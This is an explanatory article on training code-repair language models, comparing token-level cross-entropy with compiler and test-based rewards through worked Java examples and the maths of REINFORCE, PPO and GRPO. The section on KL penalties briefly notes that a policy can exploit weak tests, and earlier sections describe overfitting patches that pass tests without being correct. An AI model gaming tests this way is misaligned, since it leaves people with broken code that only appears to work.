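# Compiler and test results as training rewards for code-repair models, compared with token-level cross-entropy

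## What is a code-repair model, and how is it normally trained?

Automated program repair is a field of software engineering that aims to fix bugs without a programmer writing the fix. A repair tool takes a faulty program and evidence of the fault, such as a failing test or a user's bug report, and returns a patch, which is an edit to the source code, often only a line or two long. A code-repair model is a neural network that writes the patch. It is now nearly always a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants.

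Developers can train a code-repair model by imitation or by trial and error. In imitation, they collect fixes that people wrote and adjust the model to give those fixes a high probability, token by token, using a loss called cross-entropy. In trial and error, the model writes its own patches, a machine compiles them and runs the project's tests, and the patches that work earn a reward. Imitation needs only text, while trial and error needs a working build of every project in the training set and enough computing time to run its tests repeatedly.

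### One bug, from failing test to patch

Here is a made-up Java method that should return the largest number in an array:

```java
static int largest(int[] numbers) {
    int best = 0;
    for (int n : numbers) {
        if (n > best) best = n;
    }
    return best;
}
```

It correctly returns 9 for {2, 9, 4}. For {-3, -7} it returns 0, which isn't in the array, because no negative number is greater than the starting value of 0. A test that expects -3 therefore fails, which is evidence of the bug.

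The model receives the method, perhaps with the failing test and some surrounding code, and proposes `int best = numbers[0];` as the new second line. A script applies the edit to a copy of the project, compiles it and runs both tests, which pass. Suppose the project's developer wrote the same line. It is then the reference patch, the known fix that imitation training would use as its target.

Other candidates for the same line do less well, or do just as well while looking different:

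| Candidate line | Result | Kind of patch |
|---|---|---|
| `int best = number[0];` | No variable called `number` exists, so compilation stops | Not compilable |
| `int best = 1;` | Compiles, but returns 1 for {-3, -7} | Compilable, fails a test |
| `int best = -3;` | Passes both tests, but returns -3 for {-10, -20} | Plausible, overfitting |
| `int best = Integer.MIN_VALUE;` | Right for every non-empty array | Plausible, correct |

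A patch is *compilable* if the compiler accepts the patched program, and *plausible* if the program passes every available test. A *correct* patch does what the fix should do, whether or not it matches the reference. An *overfitting* patch is plausible but not correct.

A model's patch may fail even the most basic requirement, which is to compile. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, describe Repilot, a system that uses a Java code-completion engine during generation to rule out tokens that can't lead to valid code. When it generated 5,000 patches per bug, 59% of those patches compiled.

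### What a test run can certify

In the example, the test on {-3, -7} fails before the repair and must pass after it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI benchmarks, uses the standard name for such tests, Fail-to-Pass. The test on {2, 9, 4} is Pass-to-Pass because it passed before the repair and must still pass afterward. Suppose the model had left the second line alone and changed the last one to `return numbers[0];`. The method would then return -3 for {-3, -7}, so the Fail-to-Pass test would pass. But it would also return 2 for {2, 9, 4}, so only the Pass-to-Pass test would fail and show that the patch broke the method.

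Passing tests show only that the program behaves correctly on the inputs they try. Neither test here tries an empty array. Given an empty array, the original method returned 0, the reference patch crashes, and the `MIN_VALUE` version returns roughly minus two billion. Whether any of these counts as a new bug depends on what the rest of the program expects.

Tests can also reject a good patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from that benchmark that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

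In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test file for pylint, a Python code checker, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that uses a different name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem from the mathematics library sympy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the developer fixed all three together.

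These 138 were problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, but at least about 82 of the 500 had a serious flaw. If a reward is based on tests like these, some correct patches get no reward.

### Tokens and the cross-entropy loss

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. A tokenizer might split the reference line into eight tokens: `int`, `best`, `=`, `numbers`, `[`, `0`, `]` and `;`. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It writes a patch by repeating this step, one token at a time.

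Imitation training takes a pair, the buggy code and its reference patch, and measures how much probability the model gives to the patch. Write $x$ for the input (the buggy code and whatever comes with it), $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reference patch, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

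Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token at that position. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability falls to zero. (Some implementations leave out the division by $T$ and just add up the terms.)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to seven of the eight tokens but only 0.2 to `numbers`, because it gives a higher probability to another constant there. Using natural logarithms, each of the seven tokens has a loss of about 0.105, and `numbers` has a loss of 1.609. The total is 2.35 and the average is 0.29, with over two thirds of the total coming from `numbers`. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which pushes the reference token's score up at each position and every other token's score down. Repeating this over a large set of pairs is called supervised fine-tuning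 (SFT) if the model has already been trained on general text and code.

In the formula, the part after the bar shows that each token's probability depends on the *reference's* earlier tokens, not on the ones the model would have written itself. If the model would have put `0` in place of `numbers`, the loss penalizes that mistake, but the next prediction still follows `numbers`. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training efficient because the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs, can score all eight positions in one pass. It also gives a separate error signal for every token. When the model repairs a new bug, it has no reference, and every token it writes becomes input for the next one. An early mistake therefore leaves it continuing from a kind of partial patch that never appeared in training.

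One way to generate a patch from the model's probabilities is to choose the most likely token at each step, which gives a single patch. Beam search instead produces a ranked list of patches. At each step, it extends several partial patches with every possible next token, multiplies the token probabilities along each extended patch, and keeps only the $k$ most probable. *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2022), for example, compares repair systems on their top 30 and top 100 candidates.

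Sampling instead draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens them. Repeated runs can produce different patches, which is useful when tests are available to choose among them. Policy-gradient methods also use sampling, because they train the model by making sampled patches more or less likely according to their reward.

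### Benchmarks and scores

Four benchmarks matter most for the experiments on this question:

- Defects4J has over 800 real bugs from open-source Java libraries, with the tests that expose them.
- QuixBugs has 40 short algorithmic programs with a bug in each, in both Python and Java.
- HumanEvalFix plants a bug in each of 164 short functions, in six programming languages.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects. Each gives the model a project and the text of an issue, meaning a user's report on the code-hosting site GitHub.

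SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular repositories (Martinez and Franch, 2026). Their paper, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, points out that SWE-bench, unlike Defects4J, doesn't supply a test that exposes the bug along with the report, which changes the task a good deal. The tests exist, but the model can't see them, as OpenAI said when it launched the subset in August 2024.

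Code-repair models are usually scored by pass@$k$, the share of bugs for which at least one of $k$ candidate patches passes the tests. A plausible patch therefore counts even if it overfits the tests, unless someone checks further. A larger $k$ gives the model more chances at each bug, so scores with very different values of $k$ are not comparable. Yang and colleagues found Defects4J results with $k$ ranging from 1 to 5,000.

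Code-repair models also differ in whether they are given the bug's location. The model in the example above had only a seven-line method to search, so it was given the approximate location. Ye and colleagues likewise feed their model the buggy code and, separately, ten lines of context around it. Of the 66 repair systems in Yang and colleagues' survey, ten assume a perfectly known fault location or something close to it. Providing the location is a fair way to isolate the skill of writing patches, but it leaves out a large part of debugging. On SWE-bench, the model must first find the fault in a whole repository.

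Because of these differences, very few published scores are comparable. Yang and colleagues counted 2,145 pairings among their 66 systems. In 100 of these pairs, both systems had results on the same benchmark, and only one of those pairs also matched on the metric, the base model and the other main conditions. Both systems in that pair used supervised training. Evidence on whether test rewards beat cross-entropy therefore has to come from experiments within individual papers that start from one model and change the training.

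In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same, partly because of its faulty tests and partly because of contamination, the leaking of benchmark answers into training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite details of some problems or their reference patches from memory. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats OpenAI's decision as the most visible case of a problem researchers had flagged for years. Contamination probably matters less when comparing one base model before and after further training, since both versions share the same pretraining, but the further training could still change how readily the model reproduces a memorised fix.

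### From translation to reinforcement learning

Program repair tools relied on tests long before they used neural networks. GenProg, an early search-based tool, mutated the faulty program and kept the variants that passed more tests. SemFix and Nopol derived fixes from logical constraints. The neural systems that followed in the late 2010s did not use tests in training. They treated repair as translation from buggy code to fixed code, and learned from bug-fix pairs mined from version histories, eventually millions of them. According to Ye and colleagues, all earlier neural repair systems were trained with cross-entropy. Their system, RewardRepair, was an attempt to include compiler and test results in the loss.

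Once large language models were available, much of the specialised training seemed optional. In 2022, AlphaRepair masked the buggy line and used CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code, to fill the gap without any repair training. Others continued to fine-tune, but with less compute. RepairLLaMA, for example, froze a 7-billion-parameter model and trained a small add-on with 0.06% as many parameters. From 2024, agents became the main approach to repository-sized problems. An agent is an LLM that can search files, edit them and run commands in a loop until it submits a patch. SWE-agent, one of the first, fixed 12.47% of the full SWE-bench. By early 2026, the best score on the Verified subset was 80.9%.

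Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, became a common training method. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 175 papers and other resources on repairing real repositories, and describes the typical reward as a plain pass or fail from the tests. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a patch earns 1 if it passes every Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass test, and 0 otherwise. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) recommends test execution as the main reward for repair wherever tests exist, and names the sparseness of pass/fail feedback as the main difficulty. Commercial developers use reinforcement learning too. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 2026) presents a coding model trained "with pure reinforcement learning" on top of Kimi K3, an existing LLM.

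Only five of the 66 systems in Yang and colleagues' survey get their repair skill mainly from reinforcement learning or a closely related method, all from 2024 or later. One of the five, SWE-RL, scores a patch by its textual similarity to the reference patch and never runs a test during training. Cross-entropy is also still in use. *SWE-Master* applies supervised fine-tuning to its model before introducing rewards. Li and colleagues describe a hybrid in which developers sample many repair attempts, keep the successful ones, and train on those with cross-entropy.

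## Why can a patch with a lower token loss be a worse patch?

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that a model gives to the reference patch's tokens, not on whether the model's own patch compiles or works. Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with Math-11, a Defects4J bug in a Java mathematics library. The faulty line raises 2π to the power `-dim / 2`, where `dim` is an integer. Java drops the fraction when dividing integers, so if `dim` is 3, the exponent is -1 instead of -1.5.

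| Exponent in the patch | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `-0.5 * dim` | (reference) | Correct |
| `-d * dim` | 0.1157 | Doesn't compile, because no variable `d` exists |
| `-dim / 2d` | 0.4224 | Correct, because `2d` is Java notation for a 2 that keeps fractions |

The patch that doesn't compile, `-d * dim`, has about a quarter of the loss of the patch that works, `-dim / 2d`. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the number of tokens that differ from the reference, one in the first patch and three in the second.

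### How a generated patch gets a loss

Cross-entropy loss compares a model's probabilities with the reference, so strictly speaking it belongs to the distributions that produced a patch, not to the patch itself. In the training step that Ye and colleagues describe, the model generates a candidate patch, and the loss compares the distribution behind each generated token with the reference token in the same position. Suppose two models write the same patch, and both generate `d` where the reference has a different token. One gives `d` a probability of 0.51 and the reference token 0.48, while the other gives them 0.98 and 0.01. The loss at that token is 0.73 for the first model and 4.61 for the second.

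Comparing position by position penalizes `-dim / 2d` for all three differences. Ordinary teacher forcing would probably penalize it less. The model would incur a loss for preferring `dim` to `0.5`, but it would then receive `0.5` as the previous token, which makes `* dim` easy to predict. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the loss is computed, and Math-11 is a single example picked to make a point.

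A training step lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to that token's probability. It therefore treats `d` and `dim` by the same rule, although `d` breaks the build and `dim` begins a correct fix. Ye and colleagues write that training favours the non-compiling patch, but that is a little too strong, because a training step doesn't choose between two patches.

### Two models with the same loss

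Suppose two models assign probability 1 to every token in the Math-11 fix except the one after the minus sign, where both give the reference token probability 1/2. The first model puts the remaining half on `.5`, which is the same number in Java, and the second puts it on `d`. The loss at that token is $-\ln(1/2) = 0.693$ for both models. Every patch sampled from the first model is correct, but half of the second model's patches don't compile.

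If the `.5` model's probabilities shift slightly, to 0.4 for the reference token and 0.6 for `.5`, its loss rises to 0.916 and its patches still always work. It then has a higher loss than the other model but twice the success rate.

More generally, the chance of sampling the reference patch exactly is the product of its token probabilities. For a patch of $T$ tokens with average loss $L$, that product is $e^{-TL}$, so

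$$P(\text{correct}) = e^{-TL} + P(\text{correct, but not the reference})$$

A very low loss guarantees a good model because the first term is then close to 1. But that term shrinks quickly with length. At an average loss of 0.1, it is 37% for a 10-token patch and about 0.005% for a 100-token patch. For longer patches, nearly all of the success has to come from the second term, which the loss on the reference doesn't measure.

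### Program aliasing

The second term exists because a bug usually has more than one right fix. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem program aliasing. Many programs satisfy a specification, but supervised training counts only the one in the dataset as correct. The paper's example uses Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and puts down markers.

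```
repeat(4):              while(noMarkersPresent):
    putMarker()             putMarker()
    move()                  move()
    turnLeft()              turnLeft()
```

Both programs send the robot around a square of four cells. After the fourth turn it is back at its first marker, so the `while` loop stops at the same point as the `repeat` loop. If the reference is the `repeat` program, a model that gives `while` a higher probability gets a high loss for a program that does what the example requires. However, the two programs differ on a grid that already has a marker in the robot's path, where the `while` loop would stop early. The two Math-11 fixes, by contrast, agree for every value of `dim`.

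*SoK* (2025), a review of tools that repair security flaws, describes CVE-2017-9043, a flaw in the GNU binutils programming tools. The developer's fix checks whether `bytes` is greater than `sizeof(val)`, while a repair tool called VulnFix wrote `!(bytes<=8)`. After the developer's fix, `val` takes up 8 bytes, so the two conditions are equivalent, but their text has little in common except a variable name.

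Aliases are common. Bunel and colleagues' model, trained with cross-entropy alone, solved 71.91% of its test tasks but reproduced the reference program in only 39.94%, so about 44% of its correct programs were aliases. Exact matches are even rarer when models fix real repositories. *SWE-RL* (2025) tried a reward of 1 for reproducing the developer's patch exactly and 0 for anything else, and the average reward was still about zero when training ended.

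### Exposure bias

Teacher forcing adds a further mismatch, because a model trained to continue from the reference's tokens has to continue from its own when it repairs a new bug. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this exposure bias and warned that errors would accumulate. Even a small error can stop code from compiling. For example, if a model repairing the `largest` method writes `int max` where the reference has `int best`, the rest of the method still refers to `best`, which is no longer declared.

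One remedy, feeding the model some of its own tokens during training while keeping the reference tokens as targets, can teach it wrong continuations, as Ranzato and colleagues point out. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. In Math-11, a model that had written `-dim /` would learn to continue with `dim`, which gives an exponent of -1 whatever the dimension. Once a patch has departed from the reference, the remaining reference tokens are no longer the right targets, and finding the right ones requires a way to judge the patch the model is writing.

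Researchers disagree about how much damage exposure bias does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured errors accumulating in language models trained with teacher forcing. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that the problem is more serious for whole programs than for ordinary text. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) argues that a model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under teacher forcing, so accumulating errors are a failure to generalise to new inputs rather than an inherent defect of the method.

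### Does similar text mean working code?

There is more evidence about text similarity than about token loss. Unlike the loss, a similarity score compares finished texts, but both reward closeness to a reference. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts short runs of tokens that a text shares with the reference. CodeBLEU also compares the programs' syntax and how data moves through them.

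*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports BLEU scores for programs that OpenAI's Codex model wrote for 164 Python problems. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

In a newer study, *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) tested decompilation, the translation of machine code back into a more readable form. They generated 1,024 random C programs that each compute a checksum, so a mistranslation would produce a wrong number. They compiled the programs, had a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta decompile them, and ran the results. Among translations that compiled, the correlation between similarity and correctness ranged from -0.13 to 0.35, depending on the similarity score and the compiler settings. With compiler optimisation off, the mean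 CodeBLEU score was 0.84 for translations that worked and 0.85 for those that didn't. Random C programs are very different from bug fixes, but the checksum is a stricter test of correctness than most projects' test suites.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) tested CodeBLEU on 1,000 pairs of programs that do the same job at different speeds. CodeBLEU's scores followed the programs' surface similarity, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, whereas a score that measured function would rate every pair the same.

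Similarity scores are better for comparing whole models than for judging single programs. *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, finds that models' CodeBLEU scores broadly agree with how often their programs work. The agreement is loose on concurrent code, where several parts of a program run at once. In *CONCUR* (2026), most models have CodeBLEU scores between 0.45 and 0.58, and two models with very low pass rates score 0.47 to 0.50.

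A weak signal can still be good enough to train on. In *SWE-RL*, a graded similarity reward improved repair where the exact-match reward provided almost no signal. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also improved a repair model by rewarding similarity to the human patch, though it found that text similarity below 0.5 was an unreliable guide.

*The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (2025) also gives direct evidence about the loss in repair. It fine-tuned ten models on bug-fix pairs with cross-entropy, then had each write ten patches per bug. The table below shows three of the models before fine-tuning and after three passes through the data. The loss is measured on held-out pairs, and the other columns show the number of bugs with at least one plausible patch.

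| Model | Loss | QuixBugs (40 bugs) | HumanEval-Java (163) | Defects4J (219) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3b | 0.75 → 0.56 | 33 → 15 | 94 → 64 | 72 → 80 |
| StarCoder-3b | 0.89 → 0.66 | 32 → 11 | 94 → 37 | 63 → 63 |
| CodeT5-base | 4.78 → 0.52 | 0 → 17 | 4 → 39 | 8 → 75 |

Validation loss fell for all three models. CodeT5, which could hardly repair anything at first, improved on all three benchmarks, while the two stronger models lost much of their ability on two of them. The paper attributes the decline to differences between the training bugs and the benchmark bugs. The table shows that a falling validation loss is a poor guide to how well a model repairs other bugs, but it can't show that cross-entropy itself caused the decline, because the loss and the test results come from different sets of bugs.

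A model's loss can also rise while its repairs improve. Between the first and third passes, StarCoder-3b's loss rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66, but its exact matches on the same held-back pairs rose from 11% to 24%, and its plausible repairs on HumanEval-Java rose from 26 to 37. This can happen when a model's first choice is right more often but the model assigns higher probability to its wrong choices, because a logarithmic loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

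### The case for cross-entropy

The examples so far judge cross-entropy on one reference at a time, but training averages it over a whole dataset. Write $h(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a developer faced with input $x$ writes patch $y$. The average total loss over developers' patches is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim h}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(h) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

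$H(h)$ is the entropy of the developers' choices, which the model can't change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from theirs, and it is zero only when the two are identical. With enough data and capacity, the best possible model therefore writes patches as developers do, and developers' fixes mostly compile. (Old versions of projects often fail to build years later, but usually because a dependency has gone missing.)

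This answers much of the aliasing complaint. If half of developers write `0.5` and half write `.5`, the `.5` model is optimal, and its remaining loss of 0.693 comes entirely from the developers' disagreement. The `d` model could still improve, because developers don't submit undefined variables and more training data would lower the probability it gives to `d`.

There is also a theoretical reply to the exposure bias argument. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a result for models that can represent the data's distribution. On any quality measure between 0 and 1, such as whether a patch works, the model's expected score falls short of the data's by at most an amount that shrinks as examples are added. For a given set of candidate models, this limit does not depend on the length of the text. The result comes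 from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), which accordingly suggests that the errors seen in practice may come from the architecture, the data or the optimisation.

Bunel and colleagues' model apparently learned the grammar from its million training programs, since adding a handwritten syntax checker raised accuracy only from 71.91% to 72.07%. A model's probabilities also help somewhat in identifying correct programs. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a fine-tuned Codex and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. This solved 44.5% of problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% when using the tests to choose.

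In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a graph-reasoning experiment in which a model's divergence from the data kept improving during training, while the chance of finding a right answer among many samples sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success. A model has good coverage if it rarely gives a good answer far less probability than the data does. They prove that next-token training tends to produce good coverage, and can do so well before the loss is low. This would make cross-entropy good preparation for reinforcement learning, which can only reward patches that the model sometimes writes.

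Cross-entropy also scores each token without running any code, so a model can train on far more data. Ye and colleagues had about 3.5 million bug-fix pairs for their cross-entropy stage, but only 123 bugs that met the requirements for their execution stage.

### What the defence leaves standing

Even a model with the lowest possible token loss is only as good as its training data. If one in twenty of the fixes mined from version histories is wrong, a model that imitates them perfectly will write wrong fixes at the same rate, and nothing in the loss trains it to do better than the developers did.

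Real models also fall short of the optimum. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when a model can't fully represent the data's distribution, the error from next-token training can grow in proportion to the length of the text, even if a much better model of the same kind exists. No objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can fully avoid this. Exposure bias therefore remains a practical problem, especially for long patches. The tie between the `.5` and `d` models also remains, because when a model misplaces probability, the loss on a given reference is the same whether that probability falls on harmless alternatives or on tokens that break the build.

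Even a model with the lowest possible cross-entropy can write patches that don't compile, because it may see only a few lines around the bug, while the developer could see the whole project. Suppose the natural fix calls a helper function defined in another file, and that the function is named `size()` in half of similar projects and `length()` in the other half. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each name equal probability, and half of the resulting patches won't compile. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the name isn't in the input. A model trained to make its patches compile could instead avoid the helper and write out the calculation in full, which few developers would do but which works in every project. Missing names are a common cause of failure in practice. Ye and colleagues examined 1,883 non-compiling patches, and in 606 of them the first error was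 that the compiler couldn't find a symbol.

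## How does a compiler or test result become a gradient?

Training adjusts a model's weights by following a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Cross-entropy has a usable gradient because the probability of each reference token changes smoothly with the weights. A test result doesn't, because the model first turns its probabilities into actual tokens, and a compiler and test suite then process the finished text. A tiny change to a weight almost always leaves the patch and its result the same, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally the change swaps one token for another, and the result can jump from fail to pass.

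*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a workaround for this problem. Reinforcement learning differentiates the average result over all the patches the model might write, instead of the result of one patch. That average depends on the model's probabilities, which change smoothly with its parameters.

Suppose a model repairing the `largest` method gives all its probability to three replacements for the faulty line. The reward is 1 if the patch compiles and passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.

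| Patch | Line | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `int best = number[0];` | 0.5 | 0 (doesn't compile) |
| B | `int best = Integer.MIN_VALUE;` | 0.3 | 1 (correct, differs from the reference) |
| C | `int best = numbers[0];` | 0.2 | 1 (the reference patch) |

### From expected reward to a weight update

The average reward here is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. In general, for a bug $x$ and a reward $R(y)$ for each possible patch $y$, the expected reward is

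$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The weights $\theta$ affect only the probabilities. Whether a given patch passes the tests doesn't depend on the model that wrote it, so $R(y)$ is a constant, and the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

No computer can evaluate this sum directly, because it runs over every possible patch. But calculus gives $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p$ can be replaced with $p\, \nabla \log p$:

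$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The sum is now an average over patches drawn from the model, and sampling can estimate an average. This is the policy gradient. (The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over patches, and a rollout is one patch sampled from it during training.) The simplest algorithm that uses it is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples $N$ patches, runs the tests on each, and moves the weights along

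$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(y_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The compiler and the tests can be black boxes, since only the number they produce enters the formula. The other factor, $\nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, is a sum over the patch's tokens, and cross-entropy training computes the same quantity for a reference patch. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the two gradients in the same notation. Apart from the sign, they differ in whether the model generated the patch and whether a reward multiplies this factor. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe most reinforcement learning for language models as supervised learning on the model's own outputs.

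### One step of each kind

A model computes a score called a logit for each option, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. For simplicity, suppose the model has one logit for each whole patch. Making patch $y$ more likely raises its logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers each other patch's logit in proportion to that other patch's probability. Cross-entropy does this for the reference patch, C. The expected-reward gradient moves each logit $j$ by $p_j (R_j - J)$, where $R_j$ is the reward for patch $j$ and $J$ is the expected reward.

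| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | -0.5 | -0.3 | +0.8 |
| Expected reward | -0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Both steps make the broken patch A less likely. The expected-reward step makes B more likely, while the cross-entropy step makes B less likely even though it works, which is an example of the program aliasing problem.

The cross-entropy step is also about three times as long as the expected-reward step. Without rescaling, the cross-entropy step raises the chance of a working patch from 50% to 69%, while the expected-reward step raises it to 59%. Lengthening the expected-reward step to match the cross-entropy step raises the chance to 77%. So the reward gives the better direction, but its raw gradient can be small, and it gets much smaller when the model rarely succeeds.

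A real network produces logits for tokens rather than whole patches. Patches A and C differ by a single letter, so an update that lowers the probability of every token in A also lowers the probability of `int best =` and `[0];`, which C needs. The gradient singles out `number` as the mistake only when averaged over many rollouts.

### Baselines

REINFORCE is correct on average but noisy. In the example, half of all rollouts are A, which has a reward of 0 and so contributes nothing. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. The difference, $R(y) - b$, is the rollout's advantage. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their total therefore has no slope:

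$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The table below shows the update to the three logits from a single rollout, first without a baseline and then with the average reward, 0.5, as the baseline.

| Patch drawn | Chance | Update to A, B, C without baseline | With baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | -0.25, +0.15, +0.10 |
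| B | 0.3 | -0.5, +0.7, -0.2 | -0.25, +0.35, -0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | -0.5, -0.3, +0.8 | -0.25, -0.15, +0.40 |
| Average | | -0.25, +0.15, +0.10 | -0.25, +0.15, +0.10 |

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged but reduces its total variance from 0.335 to 0.06. It also lets a failed rollout contribute to the update by lowering A directly. The table also shows that, without a baseline, drawing C produces exactly the same step as cross-entropy training.

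The baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the rollout being scored. In CodeRL, Le and colleagues use the score of the program that the model writes by taking the most likely token at every step, so a sampled program gets a positive advantage if it scores higher than that program. When they compared versions of their method, removing the baseline hurt performance the most.

### PPO: reusing rollouts without moving too far

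Reusing each batch of rollouts for several updates saves time, because sampling patches and running tests is slow. However, the first update changes the policy, so the batch no longer represents what the policy would write. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) warns that repeated steps on the same samples often change the policy destructively. Its algorithm, PPO, limits how much each batch can change the policy.

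PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. Write $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the two and $\hat{A}_t$ for the advantage. The quantity to maximise is the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

where $\operatorname{clip}$ holds the ratio between the two limits and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. In the example, B begins to differ from the other patches at the token `Integer`, which had a probability of 0.3. If B has a positive advantage, training can raise that probability to 0.36, where the ratio reaches 1.2 and the gradient becomes zero. With a negative advantage, the limit is 0.24. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If other updates have pushed a good token down to 0.2, its gradient stays on and pulls it back up.

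Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the same objective with no limit averaged -0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. The reason for the limit, that old samples misrepresent a new policy, also applies to code repair, even though code repair is very different from robot control.

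PPO usually takes its baseline from a value model, a second network trained to predict the eventual reward. For repair, this model would use the bug report and the partial patch to estimate the chance that the finished patch passes the tests.

Clipping limits the change from each batch, but many small changes can still add up, so developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version for PPO that subtracts $\beta \log(p_\theta / p_{\text{start}})$ from the reward at each token. On average, this penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. If such a penalty applies to whole patches and the reward is 0 or 1, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of every passing patch by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, A would fall to 12%, while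 B would rise to 53% and C to 35%, keeping their original ratio of 3 to 2.

Methods differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a code-repair method, includes one, while *ExecVerify* (2026), which trains models to reason about code execution and write code, sets the penalty's coefficient to zero. According to *DeepSeekMath*, one reason for the penalty is to stop a policy from exploiting a learned reward model. A test suite isn't a learned model, so the case for the penalty is weaker in code repair, but it remains because a policy can also exploit weak tests.

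### GRPO: comparing rollouts for the same bug

A value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when only the finished patch receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the value model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and measures each reward against the group:

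$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose a group of eight patches for `largest` contains six copies of A, one B and one C. Only B and C pass, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. B and C each get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each copy of A gets -0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58. Every token in a patch receives that patch's advantage, and the rest works like PPO, with the same clipping and usually a KL penalty. Averaged over the group, the logit of A moves by -0.43, and those of B and C each move by +0.22 because each appeared once.

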